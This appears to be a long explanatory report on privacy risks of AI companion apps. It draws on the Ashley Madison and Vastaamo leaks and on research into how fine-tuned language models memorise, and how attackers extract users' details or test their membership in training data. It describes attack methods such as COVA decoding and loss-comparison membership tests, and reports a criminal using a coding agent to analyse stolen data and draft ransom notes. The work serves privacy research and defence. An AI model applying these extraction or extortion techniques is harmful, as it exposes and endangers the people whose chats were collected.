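Soon after the release, people put searchable databases of the email addresses online. These let suspicious spouses check an address without downloading and searching the original files, which few would have done. ZwillGen, a law firm, writes that anyone could search for users by email address, postal address or card number, though the commissioners found only the last four digits of cards. The company sent takedown notices, and many websites complied. This made the data harder to find by chance but didn't remove the copies people had already saved.

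The commissioners learned of extortion attempts from the press and directly from people affected. Some had received emails threatening to tell their families or employers about Ashley Madison unless they paid. OAIC does not say how many emails were sent or how many people paid. In early 2020, more than four years after the leak, the email security company Vade Secure reported a new wave of extortion emails that quoted details from recipients' old accounts.

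There is less evidence about lost jobs. The commissioners list employment, relationships and safety among the things people can lose when their reputation is damaged, but they present job loss as a risk and do not say how many people were dismissed. BetaKit's *Joint investigation with Canadian privacy commissioner finds Ashley Madison violated privacy laws* mentions two suicides in Toronto that were associated with the leak. This does not establish that the leak caused either death, and suicide seldom has a single cause.

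Some people on the lists had never used the site. Ashley Madison required an email address at sign-up but did not check that it belonged to the person entering it. One published address purported to belong to New Zealand's prime minister. When someone signed up with another person's address, the owner of that address received a welcome email with a link to delete the account, which led to the page that charged for full deletion. If the owner wrote to the company instead, it replaced the address and deactivated the account.

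Avid Life Media told the commissioners that it deliberately did not verify email addresses so that real users could deny an account was theirs. The commissioners replied that this put more people under suspicion, and that a relative or employer could still hold an account against someone who denied owning it. They found that the company's duty to keep accurate records covered non-users whose addresses had been entered on the site, as well as its customers.

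Even a genuine account was poor evidence of an affair. According to the FTC, about 16 million of the 19 million US profiles belonged to men, and staff wrote to some of them through fake profiles of women. A man on the list might have exchanged messages only with the company's employees. Staff built the fake profiles from inactive members' information, which the company had no good reason to keep.

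### Vastaamo

According to the Finnish courts, Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into Vastaamo's computer system in November 2018 and downloaded its patient database. The theft became public only in 2020, so for about two years most patients had no way of knowing that someone else had their records. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the attacker first tried to extort the company and then demanded money directly from thousands of patients. The attacker demanded several hundred thousand euros in bitcoin from the company and a few hundred euros from each patient.

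The Vastaamo database covered about 33,000 patients, and more than 24,000 people reported receiving a ransom demand. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Confidential therapy notes also appeared online. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that Kivimäki published the information of about 33,000 people, roughly the whole database, so patients who paid probably gained nothing.

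The case has more victims than any other in Finnish criminal history. In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal increased Kivimäki's sentence to six years and eleven months for offences including aggravated data breach, extortion and spreading private information. The judges thought the crimes deserved the maximum sentence but took off a month because he had reached compensation agreements with some victims. Kivimäki has always denied carrying out the attack and argued that the evidence against him was largely circumstantial.

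The appeal court had released Kivimäki in September 2025 because he had already served most of his likely sentence in detention. On 13 July 2026, nearly eight years after the theft, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which made the conviction final. The police announced that they were looking for him, and his lawyer said he believed Kivimäki was abroad.

Vastaamo victims have also sought compensation for their suffering. Piiroinen (2026), in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, reports that recent rulings by Finland's Insurance Court set the amount at between €1,000 and €2,000, depending on how sensitive the therapy information was. The court raised the awards of 11 victims, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026). This scale reflects the fact that what a record contains affects how much its exposure hurts,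 but it measures distress only roughly. The criminal judges found that the crimes had done exceptional harm to especially vulnerable people. Neither the awards nor that finding shows how many patients lost trust in therapy or stopped telling their therapists things. Finding out would require following the patients over time.

### How close a companion's records come

The Ashley Madison files mostly showed that a person had joined, what they said they were looking for and whether they had paid, while the Vastaamo files contained what patients had told a therapist. A companion service may hold both kinds of information. If Ines pays for her app by card, the company has a billing record that leads to her real name, along with the message about her drinking, her husband and Clara.

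The companion's chat log is in some respects more revealing than a therapist's notes. A therapist writes notes after a session, recording what matters for treatment, usually in professional language. The chat log has Ines's own words, including messages she wrote late at night and regretted in the morning. It may also be much longer, since a regular user can have hundreds of conversations with a chatbot, far more than most people have with a therapist.

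A leak from a companion app is in some respects less dangerous than the Ashley Madison and Vastaamo leaks. A person can more easily join an app under an invented name than register as a therapy patient under one, and a careful user who pays nothing may leave little that identifies them. Having a companion app account is less damaging in itself than having one on a site for affairs. Many chat histories contain nothing an extortionist could use.

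A companion's records can also mislead. Users write fiction with these apps, and a role-play about an affair or a crime may look like a confession to someone who finds it in a stolen file. The model could make this worse by summarising an invented scene in a saved memory as a fact about the user. An innocent person would have to explain a record that looks genuine, like the strangers on Ashley Madison's list.

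The Ashley Madison and Vastaamo leaks are famous because they ended so badly. They are good evidence of what can happen when someone steals intimate records and wants to use them, but we can't use them to estimate how often a leak ends that way. Most known exposures of AI apps have not led to any reported extortion.

### What language models change for an extortionist

The Ashley Madison extortionists of 2015 and the Vastaamo attacker did not need modern language models to threaten their victims. A simple program can insert each person's name and email address into a standard threat. Sending 24,000 emails already cost almost nothing, while reading the stolen records was expensive.

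The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected averaged 2,750 turns per person. If a turn averages 300 tokens, that is 825,000 tokens, or a little over 600,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 40 hours to read it all. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could process the same text for less than a dollar. Until recently, the length of a chat history gave its owner some protection, because few criminals would spend a week reading about one stranger. Saved memories are even cheaper to search, because the service has already picked out and summarised the personal facts.

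Karnam and colleagues, like Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, have already used language models to pick out personal details in conversations. They had consent and were studying privacy, but a thief could give a model much the same task.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. The criminal used it to analyse stolen financial data, decide how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The victims were organisations, and the stolen material was not a collection of companion chats. It is therefore an inference, though not a large one, that criminals could use AI to blackmail thousands of individuals over their conversations.

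An extortionist in 2015 could tell someone that their name was on a list. With Ines's chat log and a model, an extortionist could find her relapse, notice that she was hiding it from her husband in particular, and threaten to send him her own words. If the log included Clara's full name, the extortionist could also write to Clara about an illness she had never mentioned to the app.

Tailoring may add less to the threat than this suggests. Vastaamo's patients already knew what they had told their therapists, so a standard email was frightening enough. Tailoring would probably matter more to people who did not remember what they had typed two years earlier, or who would otherwise have dismissed the message as a bluff. Even with a model, an extortionist still has to collect the money without being caught.

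Models also make mistakes in this work. A thief would have little reason to check the results, because sending a message based on a wrong guess would do the thief almost no harm. But the recipient may have to persuade a husband or an employer that a scene from a role-play never happened.

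## How a model memorises what it is fine-tuned on

The leaks described so far came from stored text. Fine-tuning can put the same text into a model's weights, and a stranger may then be able to extract it by chatting with the model. Whether this happens to a particular sentence depends partly on how the developer trains the model and partly on whether the user or the chatbot wrote it.

### Why rare details stick

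Suppose Ines typed the phone number of her sister's clinic, and the company fine-tunes its model on that conversation. Each token adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a token to which the model already assigns a high probability adds little. If "number" has a probability of 0.95 after "the clinic's phone", it adds 0.05. A digit of an unfamiliar phone number has a probability of about 0.1 and adds 2.3. Training raises the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.05 for the word and 0.9 for the digit.

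Other users' conversations can teach the model how people introduce phone numbers, but they don't help it predict a particular user's number. The model can reduce the loss on those digits only by making them more likely after the words that precede them in that user's conversation. The loss formula does not distinguish a useful pattern from a private fact. When the dataset is small, the training program also returns to the same conversation after relatively few others, and it repeats the adjustment each time.

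Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, separated the two kinds of learning by splitting a dataset in half and training one model on each half. For each token in the first half they computed

log p₁ − log p₂,

where p₁ is the probability from the model that trained on the token and p₂ is the probability from the other model. If the first model gives a digit a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.1, the difference is log 8, or about 2.1. When both halves contain a pattern, both models can learn it, and the difference stays near zero.

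The experiments fine-tuned models on student essays with real contact details, invented job applications, and clinical cases with invented patient identifiers. Most of the models had a billion weights or fewer. Memorisation increased with smaller datasets, longer training and higher learning rates, which make each adjustment to the weights larger. Developers often stop training when the model no longer improves on held-out text. Stopping then prevented much of the memorisation, but not all of it. When training continued, memorisation kept rising until training had run about ten times as long.

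Early stopping helps least when a rare secret is mixed into ordinary text. One test mixed job applications with a few examples whose answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the input. When these made up 1% of a 2,000-example dataset, the model memorised them far more strongly than when it trained on the same 20 examples alone. The 20 examples gave the model nothing general to learn, so training on them alone stopped after one pass. In the mixture, the other 99% kept improving the held-out score for several more passes, and the model trained on the secrets again in each one. The same may happen with companion chats, where an occasional diagnosis or phone number appears among a lot of small talk.

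### How researchers measure memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when it is given p and picks the most likely token at each step. To test whether the clinic's number is extractable, someone would type the words that came before it in Ines's chat and see whether the model outputs the number.

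Running that test requires the training text, so *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calls the result discoverable memorisation. It uses the term extractable memorisation for text that an attacker can obtain without the training data, and researchers have found far less of this. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Carlini and others, describes an early attack on OpenAI's GPT-2 that verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training data. The attackers may have obtained more, but they had to confirm each match with a web search.

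The GPT-2 paper also introduced a measure of how rare a memorised string is. A string is k-eidetic memorised if an attacker can extract it and it occurs in at most k training examples. The spelling of a common word occurs in many examples, so memorising it is harmless. If Ines described her relapse in only one conversation and the model memorised her words, k would be 1.

These tests give a yes or a no, so they miss a secret that the model has partly learned. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, had already proposed a finer measure. The tester adds a canary to the training data, such as "The random number is" followed by random digits. After training, the tester uses the model to score every number that could have filled the gap and ranks them from most to least probable. Then

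exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

If the canary ranks first among 1,000,000 candidates, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000, roughly the average rank expected by chance, it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone would need to reach the canary by working down the model's ranked list.

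A canary can rank first in likelihood without appearing in the model's answers. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the canary began with a 2 and ranked above a billion alternatives, but the most likely first digit was 0. The model would therefore have begun a different number unless someone supplied the first digit.

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a US social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it. When they typed the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number, even though they had stopped training at the usual point. They found much weaker memorisation in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which had been trained on the messages of millions of users. A canary inserted 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare canaries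 showed no measurable memorisation.

### The user's messages and the assistant's replies

Developers mainly want a chatbot to learn how to write replies, so they may mask the user's messages. The model still reads a masked message, but the training program leaves its tokens out of the loss. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source training program, the program by default counts only the completions if the developer supplies them separately from the prompts. If the developer supplies whole conversations, it also counts the user's messages unless the developer turns on a setting called `assistant_only_loss`. Without that setting, the program would train the model directly to produce the clinic's number.

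Masked text can still affect the weights, because the model uses it to predict the reply. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tested how much masked text the model retains. Every canary had a secret code in the assistant's reply. Some also had the code in the user's message, while in others the researchers had redacted it there.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to classify questions from bank customers, and attached four-digit codes to some of the examples. With 10,000 possible codes, exposure could not exceed 13.3. Median exposure reached that maximum by 16 appearances when the input did not contain the code, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when it did. In the second case the model had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers put in a different code, it repeated the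 new one every time.

Suppose Ines mentions Clara and the chatbot asks how Clara is doing. If the developer excludes Ines's messages from the training loss, training on that reply would mostly teach the model to copy a name. If the loss includes her messages, the model also has to predict Clara's name when it first appears, with no earlier mention to copy, which resembles the case of the redacted code.

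A saved memory could cause the same problem even with masking. The chatbot might mention Clara in June because the system retrieved a memory from March. If the company trains on the June conversation but leaves out the retrieved text, the reply contains a name that is missing from the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the retrieved text is a poor way to prepare training data, though they did not test companion chats.

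They also found that a canary's exposure depended on when it appeared in training and what else was in the dataset. In an email-rewriting task, they moved each canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth, and the median exposure rose from 3.3 to 6.8. In the banking task, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but it rose to the maximum when the dataset also included canaries that appeared more often. A company could therefore plant a few canaries, detect no memorisation and still have a model that memorises. The researchers also warn that a model may not memorise abstract facts about a person in the same way as codes.

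### Names in hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) looked for personal identifiers that appeared in the input but not in the answers the model had to learn. The models learned to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, extract tumour details from 2,553 German pathology reports, and classify about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The researchers masked any identifiers they detected in the follow-up plans.

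They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it produced the name. The models rarely did so on the discharge summaries. In a stronger version of the test, they also supplied the name's first letter. The table shows how many names each model completed correctly in that version, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
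|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

Fine-tuning raised the count for the four smallest models and lowered it for the three largest. The most striking result, a jump from 25 to 91 in the 1B Llama model, comes from the highest of five training runs. The other four gave between 29 and 36. None of the five runs produced more than 15 different names, the number the model completed before fine-tuning, so the count rose because the model repeated about the same number of names in more places.

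The researchers also compared how often each identifier occurred in the discharge summaries with how often they extracted it from one 1B model. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in extraction. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

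The paper does not explicitly state whether the loss excluded the input text. If the loss included that text, the names were training targets, and the study provides little evidence about how well masking protects them.

### How much is a guess

Models that had never trained on a hospital's private records still completed some of the names in them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent leaks are guesses of this kind. For example, if a prompt contains the name Anna Berg, a model may offer annaberg@gmail.com without having seen the address.

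To measure how much of the target a prompt gives away, the researchers divided the longest run of characters the two share by the target's length. An overlap of 1 means that the prompt already contains the whole target. They tested email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages on three models whose training data is public. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses when given the 100 tokens before each one. The overlap averaged 0.90 for its successes and 0.50 for its failures. When the researchers kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the phone numbers that the models completed came after a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax line.

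This criticism does not apply to random canaries, such as Carlini and colleagues' social security number and Schwarzschild and colleagues' redacted codes, because the prompt contains no clue to them. Nor does it undermine Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' main result, since the model trained on the other half of the data could make the same guesses, and the subtraction cancels them.

The hospital results are more open to the objection that the models guessed rather than memorised. Szep and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its untuned version, which accounts for guesses based on general knowledge but not for guesses that improve because the model has learned how German discharge letters are written. Names from letters that the researchers had kept out of training would have been a better comparison.

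Their broader count is weaker still, because it accepts any name that occurs somewhere in the records, even if it is the wrong name for that letter. When they told the 1B model that it was doing a "data recovery task", it produced 17,725 different names from the records after fine-tuning and 17,282 before it, so most of the names must be guesses at common ones. The researchers used the same kind of count to test the effect of frequency, so common names could have scored well by chance. Repetition did increase memorisation when Schwarzschild and colleagues kept other conditions the same, although frequency may predict little in a mixed collection of real names.

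Luo and colleagues tested only pretrained models and left fine-tuning to future work, so their results support Mireshghallah and Li's view that people overrate memorisation in pretraining but don't contradict the evidence that it happens in fine-tuning. Confessions would need a different test, because a prompt can hint strongly at the answer while sharing few characters with it. A model that completes "after six sober years I have started" with "drinking again" may well be predicting a likely ending from the prompt, even if it was trained on Ines's chats.

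### One model for everyone or an adapter for each user

When a company fine-tunes one model on all its users' chats, a stranger's prompt can lead the model to reproduce something that Ines wrote. The Smart Compose test suggests that a large pool of data offers some protection. That protection is weaker when a small developer makes several passes over a few thousand companion chats, and it is weakest for unusual details.

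A separate adapter for each user keeps Ines's words out of other people's models, but it is trained on a small dataset entirely about her. Recalling her life may also be its purpose. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained adapters for 50 synthetic users, making 20 passes over each user's conversation history. The adapters correctly answered 73.7% of questions about facts in the history (the figure in the results table; the introduction gives 56.3%), compared with 3.3% for the model without an adapter. When Deng asked about things the history did not mention, only 8.7% of the adapters' answers correctly indicated this. Someone who stole Ines's adapter would get a mixture of real and invented facts, with no easy way to tell them apart.

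Deng calculated the loss only on the assistant's replies, yet the adapters still learned facts about the users. The replies may have restated those facts, and 20 passes over the training data is a lot of repetition. This is one small study by an independent researcher, but it gives reason not to assume that masking protects personal facts as well as it protected the codes in Schwarzschild and colleagues' study.

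Separate adapters may not keep users' data fully apart either. *PLUME* (2026) describes a method called OPPU that first trains one shared adapter on all users' data, then adds a personal adapter for each user. The shared adapter, which is part of every user's model, could memorise Ines's words.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes replacing each personal adapter with eight numbers that adjust shared components. At 32 bits each, these numbers hold 256 bits, about as much as 32 characters of plain text, so they could not store her message. The shared components might still store it, and the paper notes that these components, the eight-number codes and the users' histories all need privacy safeguards.

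### Which companies train on chats

Under their consumer terms in late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could train on users' conversations unless the user turned a setting off. By default, they did not train on conversations from their main business products. Companion apps often give users less choice, and half of the romantic platforms that Zhan, Xu and colleagues studied offered none.

Users can infer little about the risk of memorisation from having consented to training, because the risk also depends on whether the developer masks their messages, how many passes it makes over the data and whether it removes personal details first.

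## Recovering a named person's details from a fine-tuned model

If a company's model has memorised something from Ines's chats, a stranger can use it against her only by extracting it and linking it to her. In untargeted extraction, an attacker takes whatever secrets the model produces, whoever they belong to. In targeted reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover something about a particular person, such as Ines's email address, so getting another user's real address counts as a failure. Membership inference tests whether a given record or person was in the training data, without recovering any secrets.

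Merely revealing that someone is in a dataset can harm them when everyone in it has something in common. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model fine-tuned only on people with a rare disease. Users of a companion app can also be such a group. If a company fine-tunes a model on chats from an erotic role-play app, or from an app for people trying to stop drinking, anyone who learns that Ines is in the data also learns that she used the app. Many of the people who extorted Ashley Madison users had little more than their membership to threaten them with. Learning that someone is in the training data of a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users would reveal almost nothing about them.

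### Medical and legal chats with invented people

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports the most detailed test of targeted reconstruction. Many earlier attacks used public text, such as old email collections, which a model may already have seen in pretraining. Furukawa and Oprea invented secrets that the model could have learned only from fine-tuning.

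The researchers started with real medical and legal questions and answers from Reddit. They assigned each question to an invented person whose age, sex and history fitted the post, and gave that person a name, email address, date of birth and home city. A language model then extended each conversation with tasks that required these details, such as writing to a doctor or finding a nearby clinic. Each invented person appeared in between two and three conversations on average. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and attacked the version from the fifth pass through the data, which had the lowest loss on held-out text.

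The researchers put the personal details in the assistant's replies because developers usually compute the training loss only on the replies. In their sample conversation, the user asks for a letter containing her date of birth and email address but types neither, and the reply includes both because the scenario assumes a chatbot that remembers its users. As with Schwarzschild and colleagues' redacted codes, the model cannot copy the details from the input. A company whose chatbot seldom repeats identifiers would probably see less leakage than in this experiment.

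### Searching for whole answers

To find Ines's birthday, an attacker could type "The date of birth of [her full name] is" and look for the model's most probable completions. A common method, beam search, builds many answers one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable after each token. It can discard the right answer because its beginning is improbable. In Furukawa and Oprea's example, "12/1" may seem more probable than "12/3", even though "12/31" is more probable than "12/11".

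Their method, COVA (coverage-aware decoding), discards fewer candidate answers. It extends every unfinished answer with several possible next tokens and removes any that could not form a valid answer, such as a date with a letter in it. It trims the pool only when there are 500 unfinished answers, and then keeps the best 300. It stores finished answers on a separate list. Each further token can only lower an answer's total probability, so the search can stop once no unfinished answer scores higher than the lowest finished one.

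The top of the list may still consist of dates that the model considers likely for anyone. COVA therefore re-ranks the leading candidates with a second prompt that leaves out the person, such as "The date of birth is". If ℓ(C | prompt) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives candidate C after a prompt, the new score is

s(C) = ℓ(C | target prompt) − ℓ(C | generic prompt).

Suppose Ines was born on 17 September 1983 and the model has partly memorised the date. The probabilities below are invented.

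| Candidate | Probability after Ines's name | Probability after the generic prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | 0.004 | 0.005 | −5.52 − (−5.30) = −0.22 |
| 17 September 1983 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | −6.91 − (−10.82) = 3.91 |

After Ines's name, the common date is four times as probable as her real birthday, so it would rank higher without the subtraction. But her name makes the real birthday 50 times more probable than the generic prompt does, and makes the common date slightly less probable, so the subtraction ranks her birthday first.

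Furukawa and Oprea re-ranked only the top 20 dates and the top 10 cities. They did not re-rank email addresses, because these depend so much on the person's name that a generic prompt offers no useful comparison. Re-ranking could therefore move a correct date or city into the first five guesses, but could not change whether it was in the first 50. COVA's advantage at 50 guesses comes from its wider search. When the attacker knew only a name, COVA had the right city among its 50 guesses 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for beam search.

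### What the attacker already knows

The researchers varied how much the attacker knew about the person, and ran the same attack on the model before fine-tuning to see how much of the attack's success was guesswork. They left out New York and Los Angeles because the untuned model guessed these cities for almost everyone. The table shows how often the right answer was among the first 50 guesses for the medical chats, before and after fine-tuning.

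| What the attacker has | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Name and a few keywords about the problem | 12.2% → 19.8% | 11.3% → 21.0% | 0.3% → 0.4% |
| Name and the original text with identifiers removed | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0.0% → 2.6% |

A one- or two-sentence summary worked about as well as the keywords. It raised the figure for cities from 12.1% to 20.0%, and the fine-tuned model gave the right email address 20.7% of the time.

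Given only a person's name, the fine-tuned model got most of its correct cities by guessing, and fine-tuning raised the success rate by less than five percentage points. Fine-tuning doubled the success rate for email addresses, but the model could almost never recover dates of birth. In the legal chats, Furukawa and Oprea found the right city 36.0% of the time from a name alone, but the untuned model already managed 30.4% because fewer cities accounted for most of the people.

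Allowing 50 guesses is also generous. In its first five guesses, the fine-tuned model gave the right city 2.5% of the time and the right email address 4.6% of the time. An extortionist could easily send the same threat to 50 email addresses, but would need another source to tell which of 50 cities was Ines's.

The researchers also tried a prompt that imitated the chatbot's replies but replaced the person's real complaint with a generic one, such as a headache. This raised the figure for cities from 7.6% to 22.3%, nearly matching the result with the original text. For cities, much of the original text's benefit therefore seems to come from its format, which anyone could learn by opening an account and chatting. The format did not help with dates of birth, where the generic prompt reached only 0.2%.

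Larger models leaked more. When attackers had a summary, fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses found in the first five guesses by 0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 points with 7 billion and 13.8 points with 14 billion. With Szep and colleagues' hospital records, fine-tuning instead reduced the number of names that the largest models completed. This may be because those names were in the input, while Furukawa and Oprea put theirs in the replies.

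These targets are all short and have a recognisable format. A confession can take thousands of forms, so the same search would be much harder to run on "Ines has started". The researchers did not attempt anything like this.

### Testing whether a text was in the data

Training a LoRA adapter changes few parameters, and some earlier researchers had concluded that it reveals little about whether a particular record was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He et al., 2025) tested this with fifteen attacks, several of which compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

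The simplest membership attack measures the model's loss on a text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model trained on it. But loss is also low on text that is easy to predict. Suppose an adapted model has an average loss of 1.0 per token on a routine greeting and 2.5 on Ines's message about Clara, so the greeting looks more like training data. If the original model has a loss of 1.0 on the greeting and 4.0 on the message, subtracting the adapted model's loss from the original's gives 0 for the greeting and 1.5 for the message, and the message now looks more like training data. COVA subtracts a generic prompt for a similar reason, but the original model is a cleaner comparison because it has never trained on the private chats.

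People who publish adapters usually name the original model, so an attacker who has the adapter can normally download the other half.

Ran and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They trained adapters for Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, in three passes over each dataset. Comparison with the original model raised the best attack's AUC from 0.689 to 0.775 on medical exam questions, and from 0.687 to 0.721 on conversations between people and chatbots. After ten passes, the best attacks had AUCs close to 1, though comparison with the original model no longer always helped. Deng's personal adapters were trained for 20 passes.

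An attacker cannot judge from an AUC how far to trust a positive result. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports how many training texts its attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. The attack uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model still predicts the wrong token. It adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities since fine-tuning and divides by the sum of the decreases. For news articles, it identified 99.0% of the training texts when the researchers had fine-tuned all of Llama-2's weights, but 17.6% when they had trained an adapter. They tested only one adapter configuration, so the gap may be larger or smaller with others.

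Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high. Suppose someone tests 10,000 messages, 100 of which were in the training data. Against the adapter, the attack would correctly flag about 18 messages and wrongly flag 99. Against the fully fine-tuned model, it would flag 99 correctly and 99 wrongly. With a stricter threshold that cut false alarms to 0.1%, Ilić and colleagues still identified 98.1% of the fully fine-tuned model's training texts, which would mean about 98 correct flags and 10 wrong ones.

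This kind of attack requires the exact text, which limits its use. Ines's husband couldn't use it to learn what her message says, because he would need to have the message already. It is more useful to someone who has made a model produce thousands of possible secrets and wants to know which are real. Ilić and colleagues suggest using their method as such a filter in extraction attacks.

### Recognising a person by their writing

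Kandpal and colleagues dropped the requirement for the exact text. In what they call user inference, the attacker has other writing by the same person, and tests whether the fine-tuned model has become better at predicting how that person writes. For m samples x₁, …, xₘ, the attacker computes

T = (1/m) Σ log [p_fine-tuned(xᵢ) / p_original(xᵢ)].

If Ines's chats were in the training data, the fine-tuned model may also assign a higher probability to her emails, because she uses the same names, topics and phrases in both. A high T suggests that she was in the data.

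The researchers fine-tuned a small model with 125 million weights on three collections of text, holding out a tenth of each person's writing for the attacker. The attack's AUC was 0.88 for emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, 0.66 for news articles grouped by website and 0.56 for Reddit comments. With a single email, the attacker reached an AUC of 0.73. The Enron data came from only 136 senders, so each contributed a large share, and their emails contained names and signatures. The Reddit data came from 5,194 people.

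Verbal habits made people easier to detect, and so did contributing more text. When the researchers inserted the same ten-token phrase into all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. In the news collection, artificial users with a repeated phrase had an AUC of 0.77 when each contributed 100 documents, but close to 0.5 when each contributed five. People who talk to a companion every night are therefore likely to be easier to detect than occasional users.

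The attack is a poor basis for accusing anyone. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified only 4.4% of the Enron senders whose emails were in the data, despite the high AUC. The attacker's samples also came from the same mailboxes as the training emails. Ines's husband might have years of her text messages, but she may write differently to a chatbot than to him. Kandpal and colleagues did not test whether the attack works when the attacker's samples differ this much from the training data.

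### Getting the probabilities

COVA and the membership attacks by Ran, Ilić and Kandpal and their colleagues all need the probabilities of individual tokens, and Ran and colleagues also use the model's internal workings. A companion app normally shows its users only text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports that even services that sell developers direct access to a model typically return only the generated text.

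An attacker who can't see the probabilities could ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. In the invented example, Ines's birthday would appear about once in 1,000 answers to the prompt with her name, and once in 50,000 answers to the generic prompt. The app's operator might well notice that many requests. Researchers are looking for more efficient methods. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) proposes estimating the missing probabilities from generated text.

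Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a person was in a model's training data without using probabilities. They give the model the person's name and a few clues, question it with prompts based on police interviewing techniques, and compare the meanings of its answers. Their AUC reached 0.97. But they studied pretrained models, whose training data may mention the same person in many places, whereas a companion's user may appear only in her own chats. Their theoretical argument also assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone who wasn't in its training data. Furukawa and Oprea's untuned model produced 7.9% of the email addresses of people who did not exist, given a name and 50 guesses, so a correct answer can be weak evidence that a person was in the data.

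Some commercial services reveal part of what COVA needs. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on their medical chats through its developer interface, which gave probabilities for the 20 most likely next tokens. They had to leave out the re-ranking, but with only a name to start from, fine-tuning still raised the share of email addresses guessed correctly within 50 tries from 5.5% to 13.2%, and of cities from 2.9% to 8.1%. The attack can therefore work on a commercial model that attackers cannot download, but Furukawa and Oprea had developer access, which an app's ordinary users do not have.

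Companies that run open models themselves may expose more. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can return the probability of every token in a submitted text. If a companion company left such a server open to the internet, as others have left their databases, a stranger could run these attacks on it directly.

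An attacker who downloads or steals the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, as often as they like, on their own computer, and the company sees none of the queries. If the attacker also has the chat log, they have little reason to extract secrets from the model, since the log already contains them in plain text. These attacks matter more when only the weights leak, when the company has deleted the chats but kept the model, or when a developer publishes an adapter without realising what it contains.

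### What has happened on a deployed chatbot

The COVA experiments used invented people, and LoRA-Leak and the user inference study used public datasets. None of these researchers attacked a companion app. Furukawa and Oprea cite earlier work that recovered training data from production chatbots, but those attackers collected whatever text came out rather than looking for a chosen person's details.

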